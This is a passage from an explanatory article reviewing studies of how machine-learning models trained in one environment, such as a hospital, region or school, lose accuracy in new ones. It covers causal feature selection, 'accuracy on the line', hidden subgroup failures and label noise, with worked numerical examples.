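| Income | Region | 1.3 | 0.2 |

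The small standard errors count people, so they say little about how far accuracy would fall in another school or region.

No method consistently beat the tree models. Only ten tasks had several training environments, which IRM and similar methods require. On those ten, weak evidence suggested that some robustness methods reduced the fall in accuracy from training to held-out environments, but mainly because they were less accurate in training environments. The size of the fall is therefore a poor target by itself. A model that predicts the same outcome for everyone may show no fall if that outcome is equally common in the training and held-out environments.

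Gardner and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in the new one, and concluded that improving the first will probably improve the second. But they calculated this correlation across all tasks and models together. Any model is likely to be accurate in both places on an easy task, so part of the correlation reflects differences between tasks. A hospital therefore can't use it to determine which of two models to choose.

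Gardner and colleagues found that the fall in accuracy was correlated (0.71) with the change in how common the outcome was, but had no clear relation to their measure of Y|X shift. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who attributed most large falls to Y|X shift. The disagreement may be partly a matter of definition, since label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too. The two studies also used different datasets and measures, and Gardner and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

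### Sixteen tasks with causal features

TableShift compares algorithms. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) instead test whether models that use only causes of the outcome transfer better. They used 14 tasks from TableShift and two from American household surveys, one on use of health care and one on poverty.

The researchers sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. The "arguably causal" features included all of these, along with features that might both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and features whose effect on the outcome was plausible but uncertain. In some tasks they also identified "anti-causal" features, which the outcome almost certainly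 affects.

For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. Health insurance was also anti-causal, since the cost of treatment gives people a reason to get insured.

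For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, with 50 tuning trials each, and chose settings using held-back data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training and the new environments. Models with arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only clearly causal ones.

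The margins varied a lot. Nastl and Hardt plot four tasks in detail. For each, the last column gives the approximate range of accuracies in the new environment, from the worst feature set to the best. The range includes a model that gives everybody the same answer.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal | Accuracies in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 82.5–83.5% |
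| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 | 95–96% |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – | 87–89% |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 60–80% |

In the first three tasks, using all features can't have gained more than about two points over using only causal features. In the income task, the gain could be much larger. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

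Nastl and Hardt also compared how much accuracy fell between environments, since a smaller fall might justify using causal features despite their lower accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. It fell clearly less with causal features in only one task, predicting death in hospital, because the model predicted that everyone would survive.

Anti-causal features alone predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. The chart entry is likewise unreliable alone but useful with other features in hospitals where its meaning changes only moderately.

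On the eight tasks with enough training environments, five methods that search for stable relations, including IRM and risk extrapolation, never improved on standard models that used arguably causal features. ICP reported causes in only one of six tasks. PC, another causal discovery algorithm, reversed cause and effect when it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

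Nastl and Hardt then checked whether they had misclassified any features. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of features per task. The only sets that clearly beat using all the features were in the task about pupils' answers, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, so even this exception isn't evidence in favour of causal features.

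#### What the design cannot show

The worst-case theorem requires an invariant set, and these feature sets may not be invariant. For example, five features out of 7,491 can't include all the causes of death in hospital. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their sets are approximations and that hidden common causes may remain. Their study is therefore a weak test of the theorem. It is a much better test of the practical advice to use the causes you know about, because a developer usually has no better list than theirs.

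Sixteen tasks are also too few to rule out that causal features win occasionally. If they won in one task in five, the chance of seeing no wins in 16 independent tasks would be under 3%, but if they won in one in twenty, it would be 44%. Several tasks also share a data source (four come from one census survey), so there are fewer than 16 independent observations.

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory. In their simulations, causal features predicted best only when the shifts between environments were strong. They suggest that environments in ordinary tabular data may contain much the same kinds of people in different proportions, in which case the best classifier for one environment is the best for all. They also question whether causes have the same effect everywhere, and point to research in which smaller classes helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California. They conclude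 that people who recommend causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods perform best.

### Do benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reply in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular datasets couldn't have shown such a win. A test reveals reliance on an unstable feature only if that feature becomes misleading in the test environment. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, says that a non-causal correlation must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

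Researchers can train many models and plot each model's accuracy in the training environments against its accuracy in the new one. If the points lie close to a rising line, the pattern is called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues treat this pattern as a warning sign because they prove that a test meeting their conditions should not show such a strong positive correlation.

The hospital example shows why. Take three lines that give increasing weight to the chart entry, and try them in hospital C and in a milder hospital with Var(X1) = 1 and b = 1.5:

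| Line | Average error in A and B | Error in milder hospital | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.66·X1 + 0.19·X2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.32·X1 + 0.39·X2 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 3.21 |

In the milder hospital, the lines that did better in training also do better in the test, but in C the order reverses. A benchmark made only of hospitals like the milder one would always favour the pooled line, however much that line relied on charting.

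Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the image datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS. They recommend prioritizing datasets without it, and warn against averaging results across datasets with and without it.

If researchers keep only the tests in which shortcuts fail, methods that remove shortcuts will look good, but the results won't show how often shortcuts fail in practice. Such tests can show whether a method can remove an unstable feature, but a hospital deciding whether to use the method also needs to know how likely it is to resemble C.

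### Failures hidden inside a good average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such failures inside the existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test cases each model got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of the test cases, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy in the training environments. These are the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below:

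| Dataset | All test cases | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (drawings and photographs) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

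On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all test cases and −0.60 in the subset. The average can improve while the majority gets worse, if the rest improve enough. For example, a 2-point loss on 77% of patients and a 20-point gain on the other 23% give an average gain of about 3 points.

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations with another. The effect was weaker when the two groups used entirely different network designs, but the conclusions held. Randomly chosen subsets still showed the positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets aren't simply the hardest cases.

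The X-ray subset differed from the full test set in the proportions of patients by sex and race, and in the proportions with support devices and with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. For the other image datasets, an attempt to describe the subsets automatically gave inconsistent results. Finding a subset requires the test outcomes, so without a description of the subset, a new hospital can't tell whether its patients resemble it.

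Differences in labelling could also explain the X-ray result. Cohen and colleagues found that some labels are used differently in different X-ray datasets. If the test hospital labels certain images by its own criteria, the predictions of a model that has learned the training criteria well will match those labels less often than a poor model's predictions do. That would produce a negative correlation without any shortcut in the image. The control with the most misclassified cases is evidence against uniform labelling errors, but a systematic difference in criteria is harder to exclude.

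### When noisy labels reverse the correlation

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify a different cause of reversal, which depends on how long developers train a model. A model that fits every training case has to memorise any wrong labels. The useful features can't explain those labels, so the model relies on irrelevant details, which the paper calls nuisance features. This may do little harm on new cases from the same source, but those details can change in a new environment.

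They tested this on satellite images in which the type of land use was artificially correlated with the region. They trained more than 400 models, some on data with label noise added at a rate of 0.5. Among models that fitted the noisy training data perfectly, those with higher accuracy in the training environment tended to have lower accuracy in the new one. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive for models trained without the noise, and positive but weaker for models that fitted the noisy data imperfectly. On Colored MNIST, the correlation also became negative once the label noise was high enough.

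Their theorem applies to a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. The new environment shifts those features by random amounts with spread σ, on average against the classifier, and γ measures how strongly. If no positive case originally has a score above C, and C is at most τγk, then the chance that the shift reverses a positive prediction is at least

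1 − exp(−k·(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, this minimum rises from 12% with 25 nuisance features to 99.97% with 100, because the shifts add up across features even though each weight is small.

More training data can make transfer worse when the labels are noisy. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy in the training environment but lowered it in the new one, because the model used more of the irrelevant features to fit a growing number of wrong labels. Hospital diagnoses are often noisy, so a developer who trains a large network on them should stop training before the network fits every case. The result applies less to a heavily regularised regression, which can't memorise individual patients.

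A negative correlation across models between accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in held-out ones may come from a reversed shortcut, memorised noise or different labelling criteria. Each needs a different remedy, which makes accuracy on the line harder to use as a diagnostic.

### Where the two sides disagree

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt and both groups led by Salaudeen accept that standard training usually performs best on existing benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt tested the shifts that researchers happened to collect, such as region, race and type of insurance. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues ask what would happen if an unstable feature became misleading. Pooled training can be the better choice for shifts like those Nastl and Hardt tested, but it can be dangerous if a feature does become misleading.

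Researchers disagree about how common the second situation is. Some have taken accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. The X-ray subset is good evidence against this reading, because the test set showed a strong positive correlation even though the correlation was negative within the subset, which made up 77% of it. The subset is weaker evidence that invariance methods would help those patients, because the study compared only ordinary models and didn't test whether a specialised method did better on the subset.

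For an ordinary tabular task with moderate shifts, developers therefore need evidence that an invariance method helps before they adopt it. The intensive-care studies are consistent with this, since they found small gains or none. The case for restricting the features is stronger when a developer can name a feature whose meaning is likely to change and can test what happens when it does.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs in medical images that learned to recognise chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. Suppose 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung in a held-out hospital already have a tube, and a model detects 95% of these cases but only 50% of the untreated ones. Its overall detection rate of 86% may look acceptable. But a hospital that wants to use the model before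 treatment should expect 50%, and would learn this only if the developer reported results for untreated patients separately.
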